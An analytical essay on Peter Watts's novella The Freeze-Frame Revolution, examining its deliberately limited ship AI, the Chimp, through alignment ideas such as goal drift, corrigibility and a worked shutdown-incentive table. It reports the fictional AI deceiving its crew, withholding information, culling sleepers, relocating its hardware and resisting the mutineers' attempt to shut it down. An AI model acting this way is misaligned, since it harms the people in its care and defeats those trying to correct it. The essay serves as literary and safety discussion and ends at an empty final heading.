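# Peter Watts's The Freeze-Frame Revolution and its deliberately limited ship AI

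## The book, the ship and the mutiny

*The Freeze-Frame Revolution* is a short work of science fiction by the Canadian writer Peter Watts. Tachyon Publications, a small San Francisco press, published it in June 2018. The story takes place on Eriophora, an asteroid that engineers on Earth turned into a starship, where some of the crew plot a mutiny against the Chimp, the artificial intelligence that runs the ship. The mission planners, long dead when the story opens, deliberately limited the Chimp's intelligence so that it would keep to its task for as long as the ship lasted. Readers have since used the book to argue about whether a less capable AI is easier to control.

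Watts trained as a marine biologist and earned a doctorate in 1991 with a thesis on harbour seals. He is known mainly for his novels, above all *Blindsight* (2006), a first-contact story that treats consciousness as a handicap. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Watts, Peter* ranks it as perhaps his most impressive single work.

### Publication and the Sunflower cycle

Science-fiction awards usually separate novellas from novels at 40,000 words, and The Freeze-Frame Revolution is just over that length. JJ, who reviewed it in 2018 for the fan news site File 770, counts 41,300 words and notes that the cover has "A Novel" on it, though Watts considers the story a novella. *Russell Letson reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* accordingly calls it a short novel, by a margin of about a thousand words.

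Awards bodies classed the book as both a novella and a novel. Watts, in *PW online CV*, lists it as a 2019 finalist for the Locus Award for Best Novella and for the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, which goes to novels. It won one prize, the Polish Nowa Fantastyka Award for best foreign novel. Tachyon Publications' *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* also lists a nomination for the British Science Fiction Award. TeleRead's *Review The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* (2018) described it as a probable winner of the Hugo, the field's best-known award, but it did not reach the final ballot. French, German, Polish and Russian editions followed the English one.

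The book is part of the Sunflower cycle, Watts's set of linked stories about Eriophora. The first to appear was "The Island" (2009), which won the Hugo for best novelette. "Hotshot" and "Giants" came out in 2014. Watts has also posted fragments of the larger story online, most recently "Periscope Depth" in 2026. One of them, "Hitchhiker", was at first hidden, and readers could find it by collecting the red letters in the print edition of *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*.

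Watts did not write the stories in the order in which their events happen, and a newcomer can easily lose the thread.

| Order of events | Title | Year | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hotshot" | 2014 | Novelette |
| 2 | *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* | 2018 | Novella or short novel |
| 3 | "Giants" | 2014 | Novelette |
| 4 | "Hitchhiker" | 2018 | Online fragment |
| 5 | "Strategic Retreat" | 2021 | Online fragment |
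| 6 | "Remora" | 2022 | Online fragment |
| 7 | "Outtake" | 2025 | Online fragment |
| 8 | "The Island" | 2009 | Novelette |

JJ recommends a slightly different reading order, with "The Island" before "Giants". Either way, the novella comes early, and the first story Watts published in the series takes place long after it. "Giants" may now be the easiest of the shorter pieces to find on paper. Tachyon Publications' *Fold Catastrophes* (2026), a collection of Watts's recent short fiction, includes a story with the same plot, in which a gate-building ship survives a pass through a red giant star by hiding inside an ice-giant planet.

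### The ship and its work

Eriophora carries a small artificial black hole at its centre, which drives the ship and supplies its gravity. The ship builds gates, which are wormhole mouths that let other travellers go faster than light, but Eriophora itself moves between sites at about a fifth of lightspeed. The planners hoped that humanity, or whatever humanity had become, would one day use the network to spread through the galaxy. They acted in some desperation, since Earth was in a poor state when the ship left. Eriophora was one of several asteroids they sent out.

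Robotic assemblers travel far ahead of the ship and build each gate. The wormhole opens as Eriophora accelerates away, and the ship has to hurry to escape the intense radiation this releases. Sometimes other things come out of the gate too, which the crew call gremlins. Some are hostile, and nobody on board knows whether they are remote descendants of humankind or something unrelated that has started using the gates. Since launch, no recognisable human has come through a gate to greet the crew or tell them they can stop.

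Watts (2016) explains how the gates join up in *Garden Hoses and Season's Greetings*, a preview passage he posted eighteen months before the book appeared. His narrator compares a new wormhole to a high-pressure hose fixed at one end and cut through at the other. The loose end thrashes about, sometimes for millennia, until the ship starts up the next gate along the route. Then it snaps across and locks on. Each gate in such a chain leads only forwards or back, so the crew must occasionally seek out a natural black hole and seed many gates around it at once to connect their thread with those of other ships. These are the largest and rarest jobs, and one of them is very important to the plot.

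Reviewers disagree on some of the basic figures. Letson dates the launch to the 23rd century, while Di Filippo (2018), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, says the ship was built in the 22nd. Di Filippo also puts the crew at several thousand. The correct figure is 30,000, which Letson, JJ and TeleRead all report and Watts's narrator uses in the preview passage. The accounts nearly agree on the length of the voyage, giving 65 or 66 million years. At a fifth of lightspeed, the ship would cover some 13 million light-years in that time, equal to about forty laps around the rim of the Milky Way.

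Almost all of the 30,000 crew members are in suspended animation at any given moment. The Chimp can fly the ship and supervise the builds, most of which run automatically, without them. When it meets a problem it cannot solve, it wakes a handful of people, who deal with the problem and go back to sleep. It needs their help because the planners deliberately limited its intelligence. They relied on the crew for the kind of intelligence they had left out of the Chimp, but gave the Chimp the authority to decide when to wake them.

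The planners bred the crew for the mission, schooled and conditioned them from childhood, and tuned their brains to suit it. On board, the crew belong to "tribes" and call themselves 'spores, short for diasporans. Markus (2018), in *Peter Watts – The Freeze-Frame Revolution*, describes the religions, fashions and cave paintings they have developed over the ages, in the small gaps their schedule allows.

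Machinery also breaks down over such spans of time. In a passage quoted by Markus, the narrator remarks that even the backups of the backups need backups, and that by the time she thought about it, the Chimp was on its "eighty-third reincarnation". If the replacements were evenly spaced over the voyage, there was a new Chimp about every 800,000 years. The crew are therefore plotting against a long line of copies, each with the same orders.

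### One day in a million

In its description of the book, Tachyon asks how anyone could stage a mutiny while awake only "one day in a million". A crew member on that schedule would have been awake for 66 of the 66 million years since launch, roughly one working lifetime. A million days is about 2,740 years, so after a five-day shift the next would come some 13,700 years later. The crew survive this long almost entirely through suspended animation. Relativity contributes little, because at a fifth of lightspeed the ship's clocks lose only about two percent against those at home.

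The phrase probably overstates how often the narrator is awake. Letson writes that she has hardly aged when the story opens, which is hard to reconcile with 66 years of waking life. In an interview that Tachyon Publications carried in *Incredibly smart and imaginative*, Watts let the one-in-a-million figure stand, but his reasoning also suggests a lower one. He explained that the book is a single chapter in a story lasting billions of years, and that the narrator has to be alive at the end of it, so he assumed a normal human lifespan and worked backwards. At one day in a million, she would be awake for a thousand years in every billion. If she had sixty waking years to spread over two billion, she could be awake for only about one day in 33 million.

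Even by the generous figure of one day awake in a million, the Chimp is alone nearly all the time. If each of the 30,000 were awake that often, the average number of people awake at any moment would be 0.03. They wake in small groups, so with five to a shift, somebody would be awake for 0.6 percent of the voyage. For the other 99.4 percent, no human would be awake to notice or object to what the Chimp does.

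### The mutiny

Sunday Ahzmundin narrates the story in retrospect. At the start she is loyal to the mission and even rather keen on it. She talks to the Chimp more than anyone else in the crew does, and she remembers a period early in its development when it seemed to play. Her friend Lian has not recovered since something came out of a new gate and damaged the ship. Lian wants the mission to end, and she and a few others propose to overthrow the Chimp. Meanwhile, Sunday's search for a missing crewmate leads her towards the truth about other disappearances and about Lian's death. The crew come to realise that the Chimp has been lying to them, and Sunday joins the revolt.

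The rebels have to plot across thousands of years of sleep, in shifts they do not choose, against an AI that watches and listens almost everywhere, so they hide their messages in things like music and games. The attack itself needs a larger group. In Watts's preview passage, they pick one of the great multiple builds, because the Chimp will want twelve or fifteen people on deck at once. Sunday hopes to use her standing with the Chimp to influence who is chosen. The build is at a star that will have exploded and collapsed by the time they reach it, fifty or sixty "terasecs" from now. A terasecond is a trillion seconds, or nearly 32,000 years, so the attack is between 1.6 and 1.9 million years away. By the one-in-a-million rule, the conspirators will live through less than two years of that.

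The mutiny fails. Crew member Viktor Heinwald thwarts it, according to Tachyon's description of the sequel in NetGalley's *Gremlin* listing, so the Chimp keeps control of the ship at least partly because of a human. In Watts's fragment *Remora* (2022), set afterwards, Heinwald and two crewmates still rely on the Chimp to fly their shuttle home. Both Di Filippo and Publishers Weekly's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* (2018) nevertheless describe the ending as open, with some reason. This attempt is over, but Sunday is alive to tell of it, the voyage has no planned end, and her quarrel with the Chimp continues in "The Island".

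Tachyon has announced a full sequel, *Gremlin*, for 15 June 2027. It is set after the failed mutiny, has Heinwald as a central character, and continues the story Watts began in the online fragments about a derelict sister ship.

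## Why the designers kept the ship's AI limited

The Chimp has enormous computing power, a perfect memory, sensors almost everywhere on the ship and, as Di Filippo points out, control of the crew's whole environment. But it lacks insight and flexibility. It is bad at noticing when a problem is of a new kind, or when the important question is one nobody has asked yet.

In a passage that Letson quotes, Sunday says the Chimp makes up for this with "all those empty ages to grind its brute-force way down every avenue". Brute-force search means trying every possibility instead of picking out the promising ones. Extra time helps with some problems far more than others, which makes the Chimp a much better guard than strategist. With a million times as long, it can check a million times as many old recordings for a conspirator's slip. But if each further step in a plan doubles the number of possible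 plans, the same extra time lets it plan only about twenty steps further ahead, because twenty doublings multiply the number of plans by about a million. Searching longer also can't turn up an option that was never on the list.

The opening of "The Island", which StoryBundle carries as a sample, has a good example of what the Chimp misses. Long after the events of the novella, the Chimp wakes Sunday early because a red dwarf star half a light-year away is flickering in a repeating pattern. The only other person awake is Dix, a young man who turns out to be her son. The ship's robots are already near the star, collecting material for the next gate. The signal is too simple to contain a message, but it means something out there can dim a star at will.

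Sunday suggests turning the robots into a makeshift telescope. Dix objects that this would divert resources from the build, and the Chimp agrees. Sunday tells it to factor in the risk from anything that powerful. It answers that it can't, because it lacks enough information. Sunday replies that it has no information at all about something that might be able to end the mission, so perhaps they should get some. The Chimp gives in immediately and reassigns a hundred robots. Their survey will take ten months, and at a fifth of lightspeed the ship is two and a half years from the star.

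The Chimp noticed the signal, recognised a possible alien contact and called for help, but it weighed the options badly. Let *p* be the chance that the unknown intelligence is dangerous, *q* the chance that a survey would let the ship avoid the danger, *L* the loss if the mission ends, and *c* the resources a survey would use. A survey is worthwhile whenever *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. The Chimp knows *c* precisely but has no figure for *p*, so it behaves as if *p* were zero. Sunday has no figure for *p* either, but she sees that *L* is the entire mission, so even a small *p* is worth investigating.

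This kind of judgment takes common sense more than brilliance, so the limit on the Chimp's intelligence must be fairly low. One Goodreads reader thinks the limit is hard-coded at the level of human reasoning, but it seems to be lower than that, at least for judgments like this.

The planners apparently stopped the AI from developing further, rather than just installing a modest computer. Sunday believes that the playful young Chimp she remembers reached a limit on its growth. In a passage Letson quotes, she imagines it "blazing toward transcendence before some soulless mission priority stuck him in amber". Letson calls this projection, since Sunday has her own history of rebelling against the life her makers designed for her. That is a good reason to be cautious about the word "transcendence". But if she is right that the Chimp stopped growing, the planners let it learn enough to run a starship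 and then prevented it from learning more. They presumably expected it to keep learning otherwise.

### The planners' argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The mission needs a controller whose goals will hold for millions of years.
2. The more intelligent a controller is, the more likely it is to rethink its goals.
3. The planners should therefore cap the controller's intelligence.
4. Human crew, woken when needed, can supply the judgment that the cap takes away.

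Watts's text directly supports the cap on the Chimp's intelligence and the crew's role. Sunday blames the Chimp's arrested growth on the mission, and at the red dwarf the Chimp wakes her because it wants extra hands. The need for lasting goals follows from the job, which has "no finish line", according to a line from "The Island" quoted on Goodreads. The claim that a smarter controller would rethink its goals is more of an inference. If the planners could have built a smarter machine and chose not to, they must have expected it to serve them worse.

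The unsigned review *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* (2018) explains that machines are more likely to stay on track if they are somewhat limited and unimaginative. In a review for Boing Boing, the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow suggests that an AI able to solve every problem would probably go mad, or at least decide after a few million years that it could ignore its creators' orders.

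Going mad and changing one's mind are both forms of goal drift, a change over time in what an AI in effect pursues. In madness, the AI's goals become corrupted, as when a stored instruction decays or a copy contains an error. An AI can also reconsider its goals and decide to pursue something else, and a cap on intelligence guards only against this second kind of drift.

Corruption of the Chimp's goals would be a serious problem on a voyage this long. If the chance of losing the goals in any one year is *h*, the chance of keeping them for *T* years is (1 − *h*) to the power *T*. For a 90 percent chance of keeping them for 66 million years, *h* can be no more than about one in 630 million. If the danger lies only in replacing the Chimp's hardware, which had happened some eighty times by Sunday's count, each replacement can carry a risk of roughly one in 800. In "The Island", the planners stored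 perfect human genes deep in the ship's rock to produce reinforcements, but when Sunday first sees Dix, she notices from his lopsided face that even those have decayed. Protecting a goal from such damage takes spare copies and constant checking, which a dim machine can do, though a brighter one might do it better.

### Would a smarter Chimp have changed its mind?

There is a well-known argument that a smarter AI would not have changed its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent will usually try to keep its goals, because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. His example is an agent that loves books and considers becoming one that enjoys burning them. Its future self would destroy the things it currently values, so it rejects the change and takes precautions against anyone imposing it. Omohundro allowed for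 exceptions, such as an agent that gains a bargaining advantage by altering its goals, but he thought they were unusual.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to preserve that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it in the future. He also argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could in principle have almost any final goal, including building gates forever. Bostrom has also considered "stunting" an AI as a way to control it.

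If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, the planners reached nearly the opposite of the right conclusion. A brilliant Chimp that truly wanted to build gates would have kept wanting to, and would have defended that goal against accidents and mutineers better than the real one could. It would not have grown bored after a few million years unless its makers had given it something like boredom.

But their argument applies to an agent that already has a definite goal and understands it. The young Chimp was still developing, and nobody can say whether it had reached that point. The planners may also have failed to give it quite the goal they intended. Suppose they wanted a network of gates for humanity, but the machine's only goal was to meet its construction targets. A dim machine would meet them in the obvious way, but a much smarter one might, with the same goal, find ways that would have horrified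 the planners. To anyone on board, its goal would seem to have changed.

A better version of the planners' worry is that a more intelligent controller has more ways to pursue its goals, and its makers can foresee fewer of them. This is a decent reason to cap its intelligence, even if the machine never rethinks anything.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes another way goals can fail, one that supports the planners' decision more strongly. An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent learns enough to replace that model, the new one may not contain those things, and the agent has to work out what the goal now means before it can act on it. De Blanc tested a possible remedy on small mathematical examples. The agent looks for the translation between the old and new models that makes them behave as similarly as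 possible, then uses it to restate the goal in terms of the new model. He did not claim a general solution, and a poor translation could leave the agent pursuing something its designers never meant.

A mission to build gates for humans could easily run into this kind of trouble, since nobody on board knows what the gremlins are. An AI that thought hard about what "human" meant might conclude that the people it was built to serve had died out, or that it should be serving the gremlins. The Chimp seems to avoid the question because it has the narrower goal of building gates, which it can count regardless of who uses them.

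Limited intelligence probably helps here, because a machine that rarely revises its picture of the world will rarely have to reinterpret its goals. It also has drawbacks. At the red dwarf, the Chimp recognised a possible alien contact but didn't account for the danger because it lacked information. A machine with a rigid model can also fail to notice when the model stops fitting the facts. In Watts's fragment *Remora*, three crew members are trying to leave a derelict ship with something unknown close behind. The Chimp delays their shuttle because it detects one more person still to board, even after a roll call confirms that all three are present. Watts leaves the cause open, but one commenter on the fragment suspects that the Chimp has counted the unknown thing as a member of the crew. If so, the Chimp is still following its instruction to bring everyone home but is mistaken about who that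 includes.

### Human judgment on call

The planners conditioned the people who were to make up for the Chimp's limits, and taught them that the work was, as JJ puts it, their "noble destiny". According to *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, they were also meant to be content with simulating the lives of people long dead. But Lian wants her experiences to be real and her choices to be her own.

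Letson notes that the huge stretch of time leaves some of the crew, not only Sunday, with a much weaker sense of purpose. By "The Island", Sunday speaks of her belief in the mission as something from long ago. She has watched gate after gate open, and whatever came through has never thanked her. The planners taught her to work for humanity's descendants, but she can no longer tell who or what those are, which resembles the problem de Blanc described. The Chimp has been awake far longer and so has had more time to drift, but it carries on as before.

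The most flexible minds on board are the ones that reconsidered the mission, which seems to support the planners' decision to limit the Chimp. But it also creates a difficulty for their plan, because they put 30,000 such minds in the freezers as crew. They had no good reason to rely on the crew unless careful conditioning can hold an intelligent mind to a purpose for millions of years. If it can, they could have tried it on a more intelligent Chimp.

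The planners' answer is that the crew don't need to be as reliable as the Chimp, because the Chimp runs the ship and the crew only advise it. A disillusioned adviser threatens the mission much less than a disillusioned controller would, at least until the advisers organise, as they do in the mutiny. The plan separates intelligence from power, so neither the Chimp nor the crew has much of both.

It also requires the Chimp to know when it needs advice. In the story, this seems to depend on the Chimp's confidence in its own solutions, and Lian's first idea is to interfere with its confidence algorithms so that it has to rely on people more. The red dwarf was an easy case because a star that blinks in a pattern is plainly odd. The dangerous cases are those where the Chimp is confident but wrong, since it then has no reason to wake anyone. A mind with poor insight is likely to miss its own mistakes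 too, and the planners could not fix that by adding more crew.

It is also hard to produce advisers who are both loyal and useful. Dix, who grew up with the Chimp as his guardian, keeps his mental link to it open and finds conversation slow. When Sunday proposes the survey, he raises the same objection as the Chimp, and he is surprised to hear her call it stupid. He is probably as loyal as the planners could have wished, but here he adds nothing to the Chimp's own thinking. The useful advice comes from Sunday, who has stopped believing in the mission.

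Sunday's judgment has its own weaknesses. According to Writing Atlas's summary of *The Island*, the signal comes from a vast living thing around the star, which asks the ship to build its gate somewhere else. The Chimp objects because its instructions are to carry out the mission, not to negotiate with aliens. Sunday decides that the creature is innocent and gets the gate moved. She discovers a second creature at the new site, a rival that the first one wanted dead, only when the ship is moving too fast to stop. "I let myself believe in life without conflict, in sentience without sin," she admits afterwards. The Chimp would never have bargained with the creature itself, but because it took Sunday's advice, it ended up killing the rival for it.

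## Whom a limited AI obeys, and who can stop it

The Chimp often does what Sunday tells it to. In StoryBundle's excerpt from the opening of "The Island", she asks it to plot the red dwarf's flickering and it does at once, though she finds the word "obediently" laughable. She has worked with it long enough to know that it follows orders when they suit the mission. It gave her a hundred robots because she pointed out a threat to the build. If she had asked it to stop building gates, it would presumably have refused.

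On an ordinary shift, it is hard to tell whether the AI is obeying the mission or the people aboard, because everyone wants the gate finished. The difference appears only when the crew want something else. Corrigibility is distinct from both kinds of obedience. A corrigible AI lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down, even if carrying on would serve its current goals better. It could refuse a foolish order and still let an engineer switch it off.

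Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out at least four things that a corrigible AI must do:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

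This approach is attractive because the programmers don't have to get the AI's goals exactly right the first time. Nayebi (2026), who still uses the 2015 paper's requirements, calls it a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value.

The Chimp does almost none of this with the crew. It fights their attempt to overthrow it, lies to them, and replaces itself with copies that have the same orders. There is no sign of a shutdown button for anyone to repair. But the definition is about an AI's programmers, and the Chimp might have let its own switch it off without complaint. They died some 66 million years ago, leaving the crew to do the work without the authority to change the Chimp's instructions. The Chimp is therefore loyal to programmers who can no longer notice a mistake, and the crew have no power to correct any mistakes they notice.

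### The missing crew

Sunday learns how dangerous this is when she investigates the disappearances. According to Doctorow's review for Boing Boing (2018), the Chimp has long-term orders that it doesn't know about or understand, and they include killing the crew in stages as the mission nears its end. According to TeleRead, Sunday decides to join the mutiny when she discovers "the ruthless limits" of the Chimp's mission parameters.

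The orders probably came from weighing benefits against drawbacks, a calculation Letson sees behind everything on the ship, including the lives of the crew. Watts's fragment *Hitchhiker*, set after the mutiny, gives an example. The planners considered sending smaller crews who would have children on the way, but decided the drawbacks were too great. Genes would degrade, teachers would forget things, priorities would drift, and a changing population would strain the life support. The planners thought it made more sense to train everyone at the start and "dole them out as the universe ran down".

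By the planners' logic, a crew of this kind is a stock of supplies, and a sleeper is worth keeping as long as *k* × *v* is greater than *u*. Here *k* is the number of shifts the mission still needs from that person, *v* is what each shift is worth to the mission, and *u* is the value of the power and spare parts needed to keep the person frozen. The calculation doesn't include what waking up again is worth to the sleeper. As the work runs out, *k* falls, and keeping more of the sleepers frozen wastes power and spare parts.

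The order to dispose of people could also be badly out of date. Doctorow writes that the mission has only a few million years left, but Markus describes a ship that has lasted far longer than its makers expected, with no end in sight. If Markus is right, the Chimp may be disposing of people on a timetable meant for a much shorter voyage. The planners could have corrected the order quickly, but they are dead, and neither the Chimp nor the crew can correct it because the Chimp doesn't understand it and the crew haven't heard of it.

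The Chimp can also easily keep information from the crew, because in *Hitchhiker* it doesn't have to respond to anything that isn't an explicit question. When Viktor Heinwald, who stopped the mutiny, says he doesn't suppose his old companions ever talk about him, the Chimp says nothing. He could get an answer by asking outright, but he is afraid to. A crew member who doesn't suspect that anyone is missing is even less likely to ask the right question.

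### The Chimp and Sunday

Doctorow calls Sunday the Chimp's closest friend on board. Di Filippo calls their conversations "Kubrickian", presumably thinking of HAL 9000, the soft-spoken ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew. Tachyon Publications describes the Chimp as an enemy that "relentlessly, honestly, only wants what's best for you".

The word "honestly" can be consistent with the missing crew, though the two are hard to reconcile. The Chimp may want what is best for Sunday whenever the mission allows it. Or it may be friendly because people work better when they are treated well. Sunday could not easily tell which, since in both cases the Chimp would be kind to her until she got in the way.

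The Chimp's conduct after the mutiny at least counts against simple malice. When Heinwald asks in *Hitchhiker* whether it has "deprecated" the rebels, a programmer's word for retiring old software, the Chimp says it hasn't. It says it has "come to terms" with them and that they have been on deck several times since. So people who tried to destroy the Chimp are still alive, while others disappeared without having done anything wrong. One would expect this from a machine that judges people by their future usefulness and holds no grudges. Even if the Chimp's affection for Sunday is real, that affection gives her no way to stop the killing.

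### Why there is no off switch

The Chimp's limited intelligence should have made an off switch easier to build. Soares and colleagues point out that a simple agent is easy to shut down with a button. This becomes difficult when the agent is intelligent and independent enough to think of disabling the shutdown code, guarding the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building new agents without one.

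The planners made the Chimp very hard to get rid of. In a passage Markus quotes, Sunday recalls a crew legend about a cavern near the launch thrusters, filled with lonsdaleite to serve as an archive that might survive the voyage. Lonsdaleite is a very hard form of diamond that lasers can read. According to Doctorow, the Chimp's main hardware also moves every one or two thousand years, so anyone who wants to destroy it has to find it first.

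Soares and colleagues use a simple model to show why an agent with a goal may resist a shutdown, and the model can be applied to the mutiny. Suppose the Chimp has 1,000 gates left to build and the mutineers have a 50 percent chance of shutting it down first. It can give up one gate to resist them, which lowers that chance to 40 percent, or to provoke them, which raises it to 60 percent. Its choice depends on how much value, measured in gates, its designers attached to being shut down.

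| Value of a shutdown | Expected value of doing nothing | Of resisting | Of provoking a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 599.4 | 399.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999.4 | 999.6 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,399.4 | 1,599.6 |

The Chimp does best by resisting a shutdown if it is worth nothing, but if it is worth 2,000 gates, the Chimp does best by provoking the crew, perhaps by hurting them until they use the switch. It leaves the decision to the crew only when shutting down and continuing are worth the same. Even then it has no reason to repair a broken switch, because it doesn't care whether anyone can use it. Soares and colleagues looked at several ways of designing such an agent and found none that demonstrably met all their requirements.

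The Chimp behaves as if a shutdown had no value, and the planners had a fair reason to want that. If they had given the crew an off switch, the mission would have depended on thousands of groups of lonely people all deciding to carry on. Doctorow says that the Chimp wakes people every few thousand years. At one shift every 6,600 years, there would have been 10,000 shifts by the time of the story. If each shift had only a one-in-10,000 chance of ending the mission, there would be a 63 percent chance that one had already done so.

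### Plotting against something that never sleeps

The crew therefore have to seize the control that the planners denied them. Letson thinks the result reads more like an escape from a prisoner-of-war camp than a mutiny. The conspirators map parts of the ship that are unknown or off limits, and look for places where the Chimp can't see or hear. A room without cameras isn't enough, because the Chimp can also see through their own eyes.

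The conspirators leave messages for one another in graffiti, games, music and jokes. The messages have to last for thousands of years, since the writer may be asleep long before the reader wakes up. They also have to look innocent, because the Chimp has ages in which to break an obvious code. It has no particular reason to think a joke contains anything, and the crew have been making music and painting on cave walls for so long that a little more attracts no attention. The conspirators' advantage in intelligence is most useful here, because they can rely on one another to see a second meaning that the Chimp would have to know to look for.

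The Chimp's patience makes every message a lasting risk. If it ever learns what a certain tune means, it can search all its old recordings for that tune and find out who was listening. One slip by the conspirators can expose things they did thousands of years earlier.

The rebels' boldest move is to fake deaths and steal sleep pods, as Doctorow reports. The Chimp's greatest power over the crew is deciding who wakes and when, but it doesn't schedule anyone it believes is dead. In a pod that runs independently, that person could presumably wake when the rebels choose. *Hitchhiker* seems to confirm this. Aboard the derelict ship Araneus, a crewmate suggests that survivors might have rigged some pods to run on their own, and Heinwald is relieved that she doesn't know how close this is to what happened on their own ship.

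Before they can attack the Chimp, they have to find it. If it moves every thousand or two thousand years, it will move between seven and fourteen times in the 13,700 years between one five-day shift and the next, and at least 800 times in the 1.6 to 1.9 million years before the planned attack. Any location they discover early will be out of date by then, so they must find it again near the end. In a passage that Di Filippo quotes, they trace it to an "uncharted node" about four metres from where one of the ship's grasers, or gamma-ray lasers, would strike the rock. They apparently mean to use the ship's own equipment against it.

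### Why the mutiny failed

In a passage Di Filippo quotes, Sunday uses the "law of Requisite Variety" to explain why they should win. Under this law, which comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, a controller needs responses at least as varied as the disturbances it has to deal with. Sunday takes it to mean that the simple can't predict the complex, so a dim Chimp should not be able to anticipate 30,000 clever people.

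Under Ashby's law, a simple controller can also reduce the variety it faces. The Chimp does this all the time by keeping nearly all of the 30,000 people aboard frozen and choosing the few who wake. A dozen or so conspirators, on deck for a few days at a time, are much easier to control than the full crew. Markus adds that the original developers left the Chimp some tricks of its own, so the crew also have to contend with whatever the planners devised before launch.

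In the end, one of the crew betrays the others. Heinwald's thoughts in *Hitchhiker* suggest that he knew the rebels well and betrayed them out of conviction. He silently apologises to one of them, Park, but insists that "it really was the right thing to do". He also recalls misdeeds that nearly wrecked the ship. His case is respectable, because a few people were risking the lives of thousands of sleepers who had no say. Doctorow mentions the "imaginative tortures" the rebels used on anyone who betrayed them, and Heinwald still wonders whether they want him dead.

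He also got something in return. When he wakes, he first complains that he and the Chimp "had a deal", and he remembers that he was the one who asked for longer sleeps. By then he has been under for two million years, about 146 times the usual gap between shifts. Because the Chimp controls the pods, it can use them to reward people as well as threaten them. If it could find one member of the conspiracy who wanted what only it could provide, it did not need to outthink the whole group.

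After the mutiny, the Chimp abolished the tribes. Heinwald realises that it must have seen them as a source of revolt, and remarks that it may not be very bright but it learns from its mistakes. It wakes him with two strangers who seem never to have heard of the mutiny. Although the planners capped its intelligence, the Chimp still became better at controlling the crew. Any new conspirators will have to start without old friends and probably without knowing that anyone has tried before.

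### A gremlin that passes for human

The sequel, *Gremlin*, is about a danger the planners could hardly have prepared for. According to Tachyon's description on NetGalley, one of the creatures from the gates has caught up with the ship and "convinced Chimp it's human".

In *Hitchhiker*, Heinwald and his crewmates cut their way into a sealed forest on Araneus and find the bones of people who had lived there, perhaps for centuries, after a disaster wrecked the ship. Something with a ring of eyes and no spacesuit follows them in. The survivors had kept it out with a welded door. It says that they never let it in, and that it is more human than the crew.

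In *Remora*, the Chimp holds the shuttle for an extra passenger, and the publisher's description makes it very likely that this passenger is the creature. The clamps release only after something thumps against the outside of the hatch, and the creature rides back to Eriophora clinging to the hull. In trying to leave nobody behind, the Chimp brought a hunter back to a ship full of sleeping people.

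The Chimp may have followed its instructions correctly. The creature could be one of the descendants the gates were meant for, and the planners redesigned the crew so thoroughly that the creature's claim to be more human than they are might have some merit. A test for who counts as human, written in the 22nd or 23rd century, could easily admit something that would have terrified the people who wrote it. The Chimp lacks the judgment to see that the creature, human or not, is dangerous to the people in the Chimp's care.

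The three people in the shuttle had that judgment, and they told the Chimp that everyone was aboard. If the Chimp had accepted their correction, it would have left at once. But letting the humans on board overrule the Chimp would protect them only as long as it could tell who was human. Once the creature had convinced the Chimp that it was human, the creature could have given orders too.

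## How the book is used in arguments about capability and control

Several reviewers mention that the planners kept the Chimp dim, but some do so only to explain the plot. In his Amazing Stories review, Matt Truxaw writes that the designers purposely made the Chimp depend on the crew's ability to think "outside-the-box", and then moves on. A few others say why a limited machine might be safer, or more dangerous, than a clever one. No technical paper on AI safety seems to rely on the book.

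### What reviewers made of the Chimp

In his Boing Boing review, Doctorow says the Chimp "has to be pretty dumb" to keep following orders, but also that the mutineers plan their revolt by "exploiting the stupidity of its AI". His remarks suggest a trade-off, since limiting a machine's intelligence may make it easier for its designers to direct but also easier for other people to fool.

The unsigned review *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* starts from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and credits Watts with taking the "evil AI" story in a new direction, because here the planners rely on the machine's lack of imagination to keep it on track. The reviewer adds that even an AI like this might be surprisingly intelligent, and that intelligence of any kind can't be trusted. The Chimp's behaviour after the mutiny, when it abolished the tribes that had helped the rebels, supports the reviewer's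 warning. The planners capped its intelligence, but they could hardly have listed everything a machine below the cap might learn to do.

Letson describes the Chimp as both "deliberately dumbed-down for an AI" and "still a formidable overseer". The Chimp illustrates that capability consists of separate abilities rather than one quantity that designers can turn up or down. The planners limited its judgment but left it the memory, surveillance and patience it needs to control a crew. If they had wanted the crew to be able to stop it, they would have done better to limit those abilities.

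The most detailed account of the cap on the Chimp's intelligence comes from the blog Call to Reason. The blogger calls the Chimp "dumb by design" and says it has fewer synapses than a human so that its goals won't diverge from the mission. The blogger groups the cap with other measures the planners took to keep the ship the same over geological time, such as engineering its organisms to mutate as little as possible, storing data in inert crystals and freezing a large crew.

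The same blogger reports that Sunday ends the book convinced that the Chimp has a secret ally who helps it understand the crew. In a later story, Sunday seems certain that the planners arranged this to prevent mutinies. Watts rarely confirms his characters' guesses, as the blogger complains. But if Sunday is right, the planners knew that a dim AI could not manage 30,000 people alone, so they gave it a human ally to supply some of the intelligence it lacked.

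In another review titled *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, on the site Fantasy Literature, a reader thinks the Chimp makes the best decisions it can within its programming, and can't work out what the crew object to. One commenter there agrees that the revolt is confusing, since somebody else would take charge afterwards and might need overthrowing too. Another answers that the rebels want to end the mission and find a life with more purpose than building gates. The reviewer's puzzlement is reasonable if the test of an AI is how faithfully it follows its programming, since the Chimp does that very well, but the rebels object to the programming itself.

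### Watts on AI and on warnings

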